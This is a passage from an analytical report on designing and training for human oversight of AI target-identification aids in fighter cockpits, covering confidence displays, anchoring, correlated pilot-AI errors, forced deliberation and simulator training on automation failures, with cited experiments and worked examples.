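Jamming can cause a similar error by distorting the radar signal until it no longer resembles anything in the training data. Ordinary training does not force the scores to be low for such inputs, so the model may give a wrong identification a high score. A decoy is a different problem because its makers want it to look familiar. If it copies an enemy fighter's signal well, the model may classify the signal correctly and still misidentify the object that sent it.

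Engineers have several ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. The simplest is to withhold the label when the highest score is low, but this fails when the model gives a wrong label a high score. Another is to measure how far a track lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, where similar tracks are close together. A third is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning, though models trained on the same data may make the same mistake. None of these methods reliably detects a good decoy, because they test for differences from the training data and a good decoy resembles that data.

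A fourth method, conformal prediction, gives the pilot a set of labels instead of one. Engineers can tune it so that the set contains the true label in about 95% of cases. A clear track might get only "enemy fighter", and an unclear one "enemy fighter or friendly fighter". The 95% holds only if new tracks resemble those the engineers calibrated the method on, and an enemy will try to prevent that.

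These detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 unfamiliar tracks and 49 familiar ones, so only about 27% of its flags would be correct. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only prompts the pilot to rely on other evidence. It would be worse if frequent flags led pilots to trust the classifier less on familiar tracks.

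Retraining the model after a flight, as Lockheed Martin's engineers did on the F-35, helps the next pilot who meets the same new emitter, but the first pilot to meet it still needs a warning during the flight. The retrained model also needs a new calibration check, because the old table describes the old model.

### Instructor pilots in icing conditions

Wing icing and tail icing call for nearly opposite responses, so following a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied this problem with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence.

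The pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that the fixed reliability figure was 70% and that the pilots who had only this figure made twice as many errors. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when busy.

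This is good evidence that pilots can use a changing confidence figure while flying. But the updated display also showed how confidence had changed recently, so pilots may have benefited partly from seeing the trend. The advice was also wrong often enough to make the figure worth reading, which may not be the case with a more accurate classifier.

The icing result applies only partly to air combat, because a fighter pilot may not always be able to reverse a response. A pilot in icing who feels that a recovery is failing can try the opposite one. A fighter pilot can break off an intercept when the AI's confidence drops, but may be able to do little about a missile already fired.

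It is also unclear how much attention the display took. All the pilots in both groups missed an equipment failure that occurred once per session. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter saw this as a sign that the confidence display had not added to the burden. Price objects that if every pilot misses every failure, the test can't reveal a difference between the groups.

Price's own experiment found no benefit from showing confidence. Participants chose prescription drug plans with help from an automated adviser, which showed its confidence in various forms, including numbers, bars and facial expressions, or not at all. Neither trust nor performance differed between these displays and no display. People comparing insurance plans are a poor model for pilots, and they may have judged the adviser by its record rather than by its displayed confidence. But the result is a good reason to test any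 confidence display against having none, since a figure that pilots ignore only takes up space.

### Confident and wrong in an F-16 simulator

Few experiments have shown people such a score in a fighter cockpit. In a 2025 study by Scielzo and Lin, 28 participants, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against ground-based air defences. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, with five tracks per mission that could be real emitters or decoys. The software fused the drones' sensor data into one confidence score per track, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack.

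The score was right for every track in one mission and wrong for every track in another. In the other two, it was right at first and then wrong, or the reverse. Across the four missions it was right for about half the tracks, so a score above 80% did not mean an 80% chance of being right. Participants could check the score by opening the data from each drone.

Participants' trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the score was right at first and 2.37 in missions where it was wrong at first, whether or not its accuracy later changed. When accuracy did change partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly. Trust seemed to reset with each mission, which Scielzo and Lin attribute to the system's unpredictability.

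The strength of the evidence for this effect of early accuracy depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of the missions is correct. In both, the mission that began badly had three wrong scores and then two right ones. According to the text, the mission that began well had three right scores and then two wrong ones, so it was also slightly more accurate overall. A table in the paper gives two right and then three wrong. If the table is correct, both missions had two right scores, and the order of the scores is a much more convincing explanation for the difference in trust.

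Five tracks give participants little chance to notice a change, whereas a pilot on a real patrol could see many more. But if the first few labels of a sortie set a pilot's trust, an enemy has even more reason to save deception until later.

The option to inspect each drone's data did not fully protect participants from a wrong score. They followed fewer recommendations in the bad missions, so they had evidently noticed something was wrong, but they also identified significantly fewer tracks correctly. The paper gives no figures for how often they opened the drones' data, so it is hard to tell whether they did not look at it or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

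The pilots were 50 years old on average, and the other participants about 33, so the pilots in the study may differ from the younger ones who will fly with such systems. The pilots also expressed more trust in technology in general than the other participants, but this could reflect their flying experience, their age or both. The averages of 3.82 and 2.37 combine pilots and novices. Participants saw the fused score in every mission, so the experiment does not show whether they would have done better without it.

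### How the first label shapes the search

A displayed score can cause anchoring, in which the pilot adjusts too little for later evidence. In the 40-mile case, the pilot starts from the AI's score of 0.85 for "hostile" and then sees a civil transponder code. If such a code is ten times as likely from an aircraft that is not hostile as from one that is, the probability of "hostile" should fall to about 0.36. A pilot who lowers it only to 0.70 has anchored on the AI's score.

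A first label can also affect which evidence the pilot looks for. Someone who reads "enemy fighter" may check whether the track behaves like one. That seems sensible, but many of the things a fighter does, an airliner does too:

| Evidence | If it is an enemy fighter | If it is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| No military IFF reply | Expected | Expected |
| Speed of 480 knots | Plausible | Expected |
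| Signal from a fighter's radar | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Civil transponder code | Unlikely | Expected |

The first two items fit the label but hardly help to distinguish between the two possibilities. A pilot could collect both and feel more certain despite learning almost nothing new. To choose a better check, the pilot has to consider that the aircraft might be an airliner.

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) cites research by Tolcott finding that people form only a few hypotheses from early data and have trouble adding others later, even when new data contradict the first ones. It also cites a study in which Navy personnel with air defence experience showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In a third study, displays that explicitly showed Army intelligence analysts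 the uncertainty about enemy positions reduced this bias. These findings concern people's own first guesses. An AI's label could have a stronger effect because it arrives before the pilot has looked at anything, or a weaker one if the pilot distrusts the AI.

### Ranked alternatives and "unknown"

If the first label keeps a pilot from thinking of others, the display could show them. An AI that scores every label already has a ranked list, and showing the second label on it takes little space.

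A display should not order alternative identifications by probability alone. Suppose the AI's calibrated scores for a track are 0.75 for an enemy fighter, 0.20 for a decoy and 0.05 for an airliner. Suppose also that missing an enemy does 1 unit of harm, wasting a missile on a decoy does 0.2 and shooting down an airliner does 50. The expected harm is then 2.54 units for firing (0.20 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 50) and 0.75 for holding fire. Almost all the expected harm from firing comes from the possible airliner, which a display of the two most likely labels would omit. Designers could rank the alternatives by probability multiplied by the harm of firing, which would put the airliner first.

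The list can still anchor the pilot, because three alternatives look complete even if the true identity isn't among them. An explicit "unknown" option reduces this danger and lets the system withhold its least certain labels. For example, an AI that labels 100 tracks and gets 85 right might mark the 20 least certain ones "unknown". If 10 of those 20 labels were wrong, 75 of the remaining 80 would be right, which raises accuracy from 85% to 94%. However, the pilot would lose 10 correct labels and have to identify all 20 tracks some other way.

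"Unknown" can mean that the sensors have too little data, that the evidence conflicts, or that the track resembles nothing in the training data. The display should distinguish these cases, perhaps as "weak signal", "conflict" and "no match", because each calls for a different response from the pilot. Waiting a few seconds, for example, may solve the first problem but not the third. Even when the display clearly shows "unknown", the pilot may assume the track is what they expected to see, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq.

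### The Navy's displays after Vincennes

The US Navy built and tested displays of this kind in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which it started in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced teams in early tests sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat for a whole scenario, regardless of new information. The teams also confused track numbers and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

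The new displays were for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide together whether to fire. One showed a track's altitude and range over time, so nobody had to remember them. Another showed which planned responses were due and which the crew had already carried out. A third, called "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against assessing the track as a threat or a non-threat. It also listed missing information and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For instance, to call a track a threat, the officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon. The officer could send a friendly aircraft to check.

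The designers wanted to leave the decision to the officers. Hutchins and colleagues note that officers who tried earlier versions had asked for access to the raw data before deciding to engage.

Eight expert teams tested the prototype in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new displays added. With the displays, teams identified significantly more critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, when these contacts may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats and needed fewer conversations to clarify the situation.

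Morrison and colleagues could not test each display separately, so the gains may have come mostly from the simpler ones. Officers used the current data, the track history and the planned responses most. They rated the list of evidence as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the experiment did not measure whether it prevented any. Eight teams are too few to measure how often such rare errors occur.

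Officers disliked one display, which used coloured squares to show whether each of several readings, such as a track's speed, fitted the pattern of a threat. They did not use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. Hutchins and colleagues still saw an advantage in it, because officers could move a cursor over a square to see the actual reading. The officers may have preferred the data to a coloured judgement about it. The squares are similar to the three symbols that might let a fighter pilot see the evidence for and against a label at a glance. A fighter pilot has less time to read data than these officers had, but a designer should not assume that pilots will welcome simple symbols.

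### The cost in seconds

More alternatives take longer to read, so the pilot may miss the chance to take a needed shot. Whether they are worth showing depends on how often the first label is wrong. Suppose that seeing the alternatives prevents a third of wrong shots and never leads the pilot to reject a correct label, and that a wrong shot is nine times as harmful as a missed enemy.

If 95 in 100 labels are right, the alternatives prevent about 15 units of harm per 100 encounters (5 × 1/3 × 9). They are worth showing if the delay lets fewer than about 16 in 100 enemies escape or fire first (15 / 95). If 99 in 100 labels are right, this limit falls to about 3 in 100. In practice, the limits would be lower, because some pilots would reject correct labels after seeing a plausible alternative.

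The Navy's results suggest that extra information doesn't have to slow people down overall. The teams acted on imminent threats sooner with the displays, perhaps partly because they spent less time asking each other for basic facts. A lone pilot has fewer such conversations to cut, though a good display might replace a radio call to a controller. The ship's officers also had large screens and did not have to fly while reading them.

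A display could show alternative identifications only when they might change the pilot's decision. One label may be enough for a track with a score of 0.99 and no sign of anything unfamiliar. When the 0.85 track is 40 miles away, the display could show both "enemy fighter" and "airliner", along with the transponder check that would best separate them. Near 25 miles, the pilot may have time to read only the result of that check.

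Leaving alternatives off the display saves time, but a pilot who sees none will probably assume that none is plausible, when the aircraft may be of a type the classifier has no label for. The display would therefore need to show whether the check for unfamiliar inputs has run, and engineers would have to test how often a confident label shown without alternatives is wrong.

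## Keeping the pilot's judgement independent of the AI

A pilot who has read the AI's label, score and alternatives may have no separate opinion to compare with them. Two judgements are independent if one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong. Independence is different from authority. A pilot who has the sole right to fire but accepts every "hostile" label will make exactly the mistakes that the AI would make alone. A controller with no authority over the shot can still add information by reading another radar.

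In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) warns that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Adding a second human does the same, as it did in 1994, when the wingman called "Tally two" without confirming the identification.

### How often both are wrong

Suppose the pilot and the AI are each wrong about a share q of tracks. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both always err on the same tracks. Then

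probability that both are wrong = q² + ρq(1 − q).

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the probability that the human and the machine are both wrong as hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m)), where h is the human error rate, m is the machine error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the probability expected by chance if the errors were independent, and the second is the excess due to shared mistakes.

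The table uses q = 10% and assumes only two possible labels, so that two wrong answers always agree.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Pilot and AI disagree | Agreed labels that are right | AI errors that the pilot gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 94% | 45% |
| 1 (the pilot repeats the AI) | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

As the pilot's judgement becomes more correlated with the AI's, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A squadron might take infrequent disagreement as a sign of good teamwork.

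*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the pilot's overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 tracks right. Without advice, a pilot gets 81 of those 90 right and 9 of the other 10. With advice, the same pilot gets 86 of the 90 and 4 of the 10. The total is 90 both times, even though the pilot catches five fewer of the AI's errors with advice. Evaluators therefore have to score the pilot separately on the tracks the AI got right and the tracks it got wrong.

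### One picture for both

Sensor fusion can lead the pilot and the AI to the same error even when the pilot checks the data carefully. If the fusion software mistakenly attaches an enemy radar signal to an airliner's track, the AI classifies the airliner as hostile. A pilot who opens the track's data finds the same signal and reaches the same conclusion.

The pilot may also count the shared evidence twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Suppose the only evidence in the 40-mile case is a radar match, which justifies a 0.85 probability that the aircraft is hostile, or odds of 5.7 to 1. If the pilot reads the match and then treats the AI's "hostile, 0.85" as separate confirmation, even though it rests on the same match, the odds become 32 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. That is well above the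 0.90 that justified firing in the earlier example.

Evidence counted twice can also outweigh evidence that only the pilot has. If a controller's report counts as strongly against the "hostile" label as the civil transponder code did in the earlier example, it should reduce the probability of "hostile" to the same 36%. A pilot who has counted the radar match twice would still put it at 76%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that treating the AI's advice as independent evidence does no harm when the person and the AI share no evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model, however, a better AI can make the pair perform worse if the person trusts it fully, ignores the overlap, and already holds more than half of its evidence. This is because a better AI then mostly adds evidence that the person counts twice. The result is mathematical and rests on simplified assumptions,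 and nobody has measured how much evidence a pilot and a classifier share.

### Judging first, or having to wait

The most direct way to get an independent judgement is to ask for it before showing the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs that force people to deliberate. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

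Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines the last three designs, which did not differ significantly from each other. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Forced deliberation |
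|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced deliberation raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If all mistakes are equally bad, forced deliberation helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If following a wrong label is nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the limit rises to about 97%. Both limits are rough because they depend on a small difference between rounded averages.

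Even when forced to deliberate, participants did much worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. They also rated the designs that forced deliberation as more complex. Across all designs, participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

People who judge first may defend the answer they have already given, as the West Point cadets may have done. In the 40-mile case, the aircraft comes ten miles closer during a 30-second wait. Giving advice only on request adds no delay if the pilot doesn't ask, but then the pilot never learns that the AI has detected a civil transponder code.

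### A computer that works on the pilot's plan

In a critiquing system, the person proposes a solution and the computer looks for faults in it. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested something close to this with 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute flights around storms. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had the same tools, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

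On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first suggestion was poor because it treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

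On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's suggestion was good, and all ten pilots who automatically received it went north of the storm. Four of the ten who could only sketch went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the winds.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored different kinds of route on the San Antonio flight. Several rejected a western route because of turbulence near its end, then accepted the computer's eastern one by default. On another flight, pilots who sketched their own routes had to zoom in on the map to choose each leg. They saw how close the storm was and began to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. They thought more independently because sketching made them look at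 the relevant data.

The computer in the sketching version only calculated the consequences of a route and did not warn pilots about bad ones. A system that also critiqued routes might have warned four pilots about the headwinds to the south, which would have kept the benefit of sketching and reduced its drawback. It could also have warned against a good route because it relied on the forecast.

In air combat, the pilot would designate a track as hostile and the AI would respond only if it found contrary evidence, such as a civil transponder code. When the AI agrees, the pilot loses almost no time. But pilots could come to treat its silence as approval, and they may designate targets less carefully if they expect the AI to catch mistakes. Layton and colleagues report no decision times, but the pilots in their experiment had about an hour and a half for four cases, so the results can't show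 whether sketching helps when pilots have only seconds to decide.

### Showing a state or giving a command

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two ways of helping pilots deal with icing. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response.

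Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These rates do not separate the two displays. The aid was right 70% of the time, which would give an average stall rate of about 39%, so these pilots would probably have been safer without it. By the same rough calculation, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it.

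Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A status display gives the pilot a diagnosis, but the pilot then has to take the extra step of working out the response. If a missile is seconds away, a command to turn may be worth the greater risk of error.

A status display keeps only the pilot's choice of action independent, because the AI still makes the diagnosis. "Hostile" is a status, and a pilot who accepts it may still shoot down an airliner, even after thinking hard about whether to fire. For the pilot to identify the aircraft independently, the display has to show the readings, such as the transponder reply and the route, before or instead of the label.

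### A source outside the AI

Another design requires the pilot to check one source that the AI did not use. For an AI that relies on the fighter's own sensors, this could be a voice call to a controller with a separate radar.

People who have such a source can still accept wrong recommendations. Mercado's students had received the intelligence that their agent ignored, but with the simplest display they still accepted nearly half of its wrong plans. A compulsory check would at least make people look at the source, though no experiment described here has tested such a rule on pilots.

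Suppose 85 of an AI's 100 "hostile" labels are right, and a controller judging independently of the AI is right 90% of the time. If the pilot fires only when the controller agrees, the check stops 13.5 of the 15 wrong shots but also blocks 8.5 of the 85 right ones. Counting a missed enemy as 1 unit of harm and a wrong shot as 9, the total harm is 22 units, compared with 135 for always firing and 85 for never firing. If the check took ten seconds, the delay would add to the 22 units by letting some enemies escape or fire first.

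The source also has to stay separate from the AI. If a data link puts the AI's label on the controller's screen, the controller may read that label back to the pilot.

Engineers could instead build an AI that supplies what the pilot lacks. According to Kong and colleagues, this can make the pair more accurate even if the AI gets no better. Telling the AI to think differently from people is unlikely to work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly on forecasting questions. The researchers tried prompts that told the models to reason against the human view or use different information, but the correlation became negative in only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

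### Two minutes or ten seconds

If the fighter's sensors detect the other aircraft at 65 miles, the pilot has two minutes before it comes within 25 miles, where its missiles become dangerous. If they detect it at 40 miles, the pilot has 45 seconds, and at about 28 miles, ten seconds. The times in this table are assumptions, except for the 30-second wait.

| Design | Time needed | Fits into two minutes | Fits into ten seconds |
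|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot judges first | 10 s | Yes | Only if the pilot does nothing else |
| The advice appears after a wait | 30 s | Yes | No |
| The AI checks the pilot's choice | 3 s | Yes | Yes, with one short objection |
| The display shows status | 3 s | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot calls a controller | 10 s | Yes | Only if the answer comes at once |

The 30-second wait is hard to justify even with two minutes available, since the pilot could use that time to make a judgement and call the controller. Judging first, calling the controller, reading the status display and hearing any objection would take 26 seconds. A pilot with 45 seconds could do this for one track but not for four, which would take 104 seconds. They would have to reserve the full routine for the track they are closest to shooting at.

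At 28 miles, the pilot's independence from the AI depends mostly on what they did earlier. If they noted "probably airliner" at 40 miles, before seeing the AI's label, they can reread that note on the display in a second. It may be out of date by then, but it is still the pilot's own view.

### When the pilot is the weaker judge

A pilot's independent judgement can make the pilot and AI together less accurate than the AI alone if that judgement is poor. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of tracks and the pilot about 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 23 tracks in 100, and the AI is right on 19 of those. If half of the disagreements, chosen at random, are settled in the pilot's favour, the pair is right 87.5% of the time, whereas a pilot who copied the AI would be right 95% of the time.

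Evidence suggests that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which this was true on average and the combination beat the better of the two in only about 30% of cases. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, would have done better alone. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft better than they do.

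One reply is that the pilot should overrule the AI only when they have good reason to be sure. If the AI made five errors in 100 labels, and the pilot corrected three of them but overruled only one correct label, accuracy would rise from 95% to 97%. Guo and colleagues' theory supports this, since it holds that a pair can be more accurate than its better member only if confidence helps to show who is right when they disagree. Their formula for how correlated the pair's errors can be before pairing stops helping is exact only for judges who do little better than guessing, so it gives no usable limit for a pilot and an AI who are each right 90% of the time.

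Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one mistake is much worse than the other. If 95 of an AI's 100 "hostile" labels are right, a pilot who is right 80% of the time and can veto any shot would stop four of the five wrong shots but also block 19 of the right ones. If a wrong shot counts as nine units of harm and a blocked right shot as one, the veto cuts the harm from 45 units to 28, even though correct decisions fall from 95 to 80. With the same weights, the veto would do more harm than good if the AI were right more than about 97% of the time.

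Kong and colleagues would let the AI decide alone once it is strong enough. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions and perhaps for catapult launches, where nobody is trying to deceive the AI. An AI that is right 98% of the time in peacetime may be much less accurate against an enemy's decoys. The pilot's judgement, though weaker, is most useful if it does not fail on the same tracks as the AI's.

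The pilot's disagreement could also trigger a check instead of deciding the label. In the example with 23 disagreements, suppose the pilot asks a controller about each one and follows the answer. If the controller is right 90% of the time, independently of the pilot and the AI, about 97 of the 100 tracks are labelled correctly. If the controller only repeats the AI's label, the number returns to 95.

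## Training pilots on AI failures

A pilot has to know what an AI's mistakes look like in order to overrule it only when there is good reason. Training has to cover how often and in which conditions the AI fails, and which signs of failure appear early enough to be useful.

Pilots need to know how the AI's failure rate changes with conditions, because a pilot who knows only the average will check too little under jamming and too much in clear conditions. They also need signs they can check in the time available. A pilot with 45 seconds can't watch an aircraft for a minute to see whether it keeps to an airway, which may show that it is an airliner, but could check its transponder code.

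### Being warned and finding out

The most direct evidence on this kind of training comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

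In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), all the trainees were told that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. The effect on commission errors is much less certain. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is five people in a group of 24, so even a four-to-one split between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance.

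*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives a clearer answer, based on a larger experiment with 88 students. The researchers warned every student to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Students who followed the last, wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
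|---|---|---|
| Warned only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Warned, and met an earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, about 20% of the students who had only been warned made the error, compared with 4.5% of those who had experienced a failure. The difference is large and statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had only been warned made the error, compared with two who had experienced a failure. The difference may have shrunk by chance because the groups were so small, but the error counts are weak evidence that the protection lasts even two hours.

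The results for the students' checking are more encouraging. In the long sessions, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap did not close significantly over time. Their trust fell sharply after the failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. A squadron that surveyed its pilots' trust to judge whether the training still worked could therefore wrongly conclude that it had worn off.

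The students also had feedback that pilots lack, because the alarm stayed red if they accepted a wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. A pilot who accepts a wrong label may see no sign of the mistake, so a simulator has to provide one.

Skill at a task only partly substitutes for experience with an AI's failures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions about mammograms after seeing ten correct ones, and that their experience as radiologists only partly protected them. Years of flying intercepts may similarly do little to prepare a pilot for a classifier's mistakes.

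### The first failure

People are often worst at handling the first failure after a long run of correct advice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured this with the same life-support system. During training, one group encountered two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The other group heard only that failures were possible.

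In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. In air combat, that first failure could kill the pilot, which is the best argument for having pilots experience one in a simulator beforehand.

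The training also did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had not taught them to question the aid's diagnoses. In the earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses had not made students monitor the system more while the aid was silent. A pilot who has trained on threats the AI fails to flag may therefore still accept a wrong "hostile" label.

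Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, point out that earlier comparisons of wrong advice and missing advice did not separate the type of error from how much people expected it. Instructors face this problem too, because a pilot who knows the lesson is about failures will look for them.

### When exposure produces distrust

Bahner and colleagues welcome the effect's narrowness because it means people can distrust one function of a system without distrusting all of it. But they acknowledge that Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust did spread from one function to others. If that happened to pilots, a day of wrong labels in the simulator could make them doubt the AI's correct missile warnings.

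The 88-student experiment is a weak test of such over-correction. Reichenbach and colleagues counted students who accepted a wrong diagnosis but did not report how many rejected a correct one. Extra checking also did little harm in the experiment, because it took only a few clicks and there was no threat of attack. A pilot who learned to check every label completely would be safer at 40 miles but might act too late at 25. Any training course for pilots therefore has to score how often they reject correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

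### Looking without seeing

Checking more is useful only if people take in what they look at. Of the 11 students in the large experiment who followed the last wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly say what the readings had been when asked immediately afterwards. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

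An earlier experiment with 56 other students had pointed to this. Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace and were no longer paying attention to what the readings showed.

A checklist that requires pilots to open the transponder page could produce the same empty habit. Pilots could look at the page without taking in the reading, and an eye tracker would still record a check. Instructors would do better to have pilots say the reading aloud, or to pause the simulator now and then and ask what it was. Neither method adds time in combat if it is used only in training, though saying "civil code" takes about a second and might be worth keeping in combat.

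### Forty French aircrew

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) tested practice at judging proposals that supposedly came from drones, in conditions closer to a real cockpit than those of the other studies. Forty French military aircrew, aged about 24 on average, flew at low altitude in a virtual-reality fighter cockpit for 15 minutes, following the terrain. Every 90 seconds, a display showed an image with a target and a reference object, and a statement about where one was in relation to the other. The aircrew had up to 10 seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

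After the first flight, 18 of the 40 participants practised on an ordinary computer for about 45 minutes. They judged 160 proposals without flying, and after each one they saw for five seconds whether they had been right, with a compass to help them understand the picture. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again a day later.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
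|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| No practice | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

Before practice, both groups did about as well as guessing between two answers. After practice, the trained group got 75% correct and was also faster, so its accuracy did not come from taking more time. The skill carried over from a desk to a simulated flight, which suggests that some of this training can be cheap. However, the comparison group had no other training, so the study cannot show that this drill is better than 45 minutes of another kind of training. Perceived workload fell equally in both groups.

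The drill taught people to read a spatial relationship from an image, but not to identify a target or recognize when a drone's proposals are likely to be wrong. Half of the statements were false in both practice and flight, whereas a useful drone would be wrong much less often.

If the trained aircrew kept their 25% error rate for both true and false proposals, and only 10 of 1,000 proposals were false, they would catch seven or eight of the false ones but reject about 248 of the 990 true ones. If accepting a false proposal is nine times as harmful as rejecting a true one, accepting everything would do 90 units of harm and relying on their own judgement would do 270. Their judgement would reduce harm only if more than about 3.6% of proposals were false. Aircrew who knew that errors were rare would probably reject a proposal only when they felt sure, so they would accept many of the true ones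 they would otherwise have rejected. But they might also stop looking closely. The French study cannot show which effect would be larger.

### How often the simulator should fail

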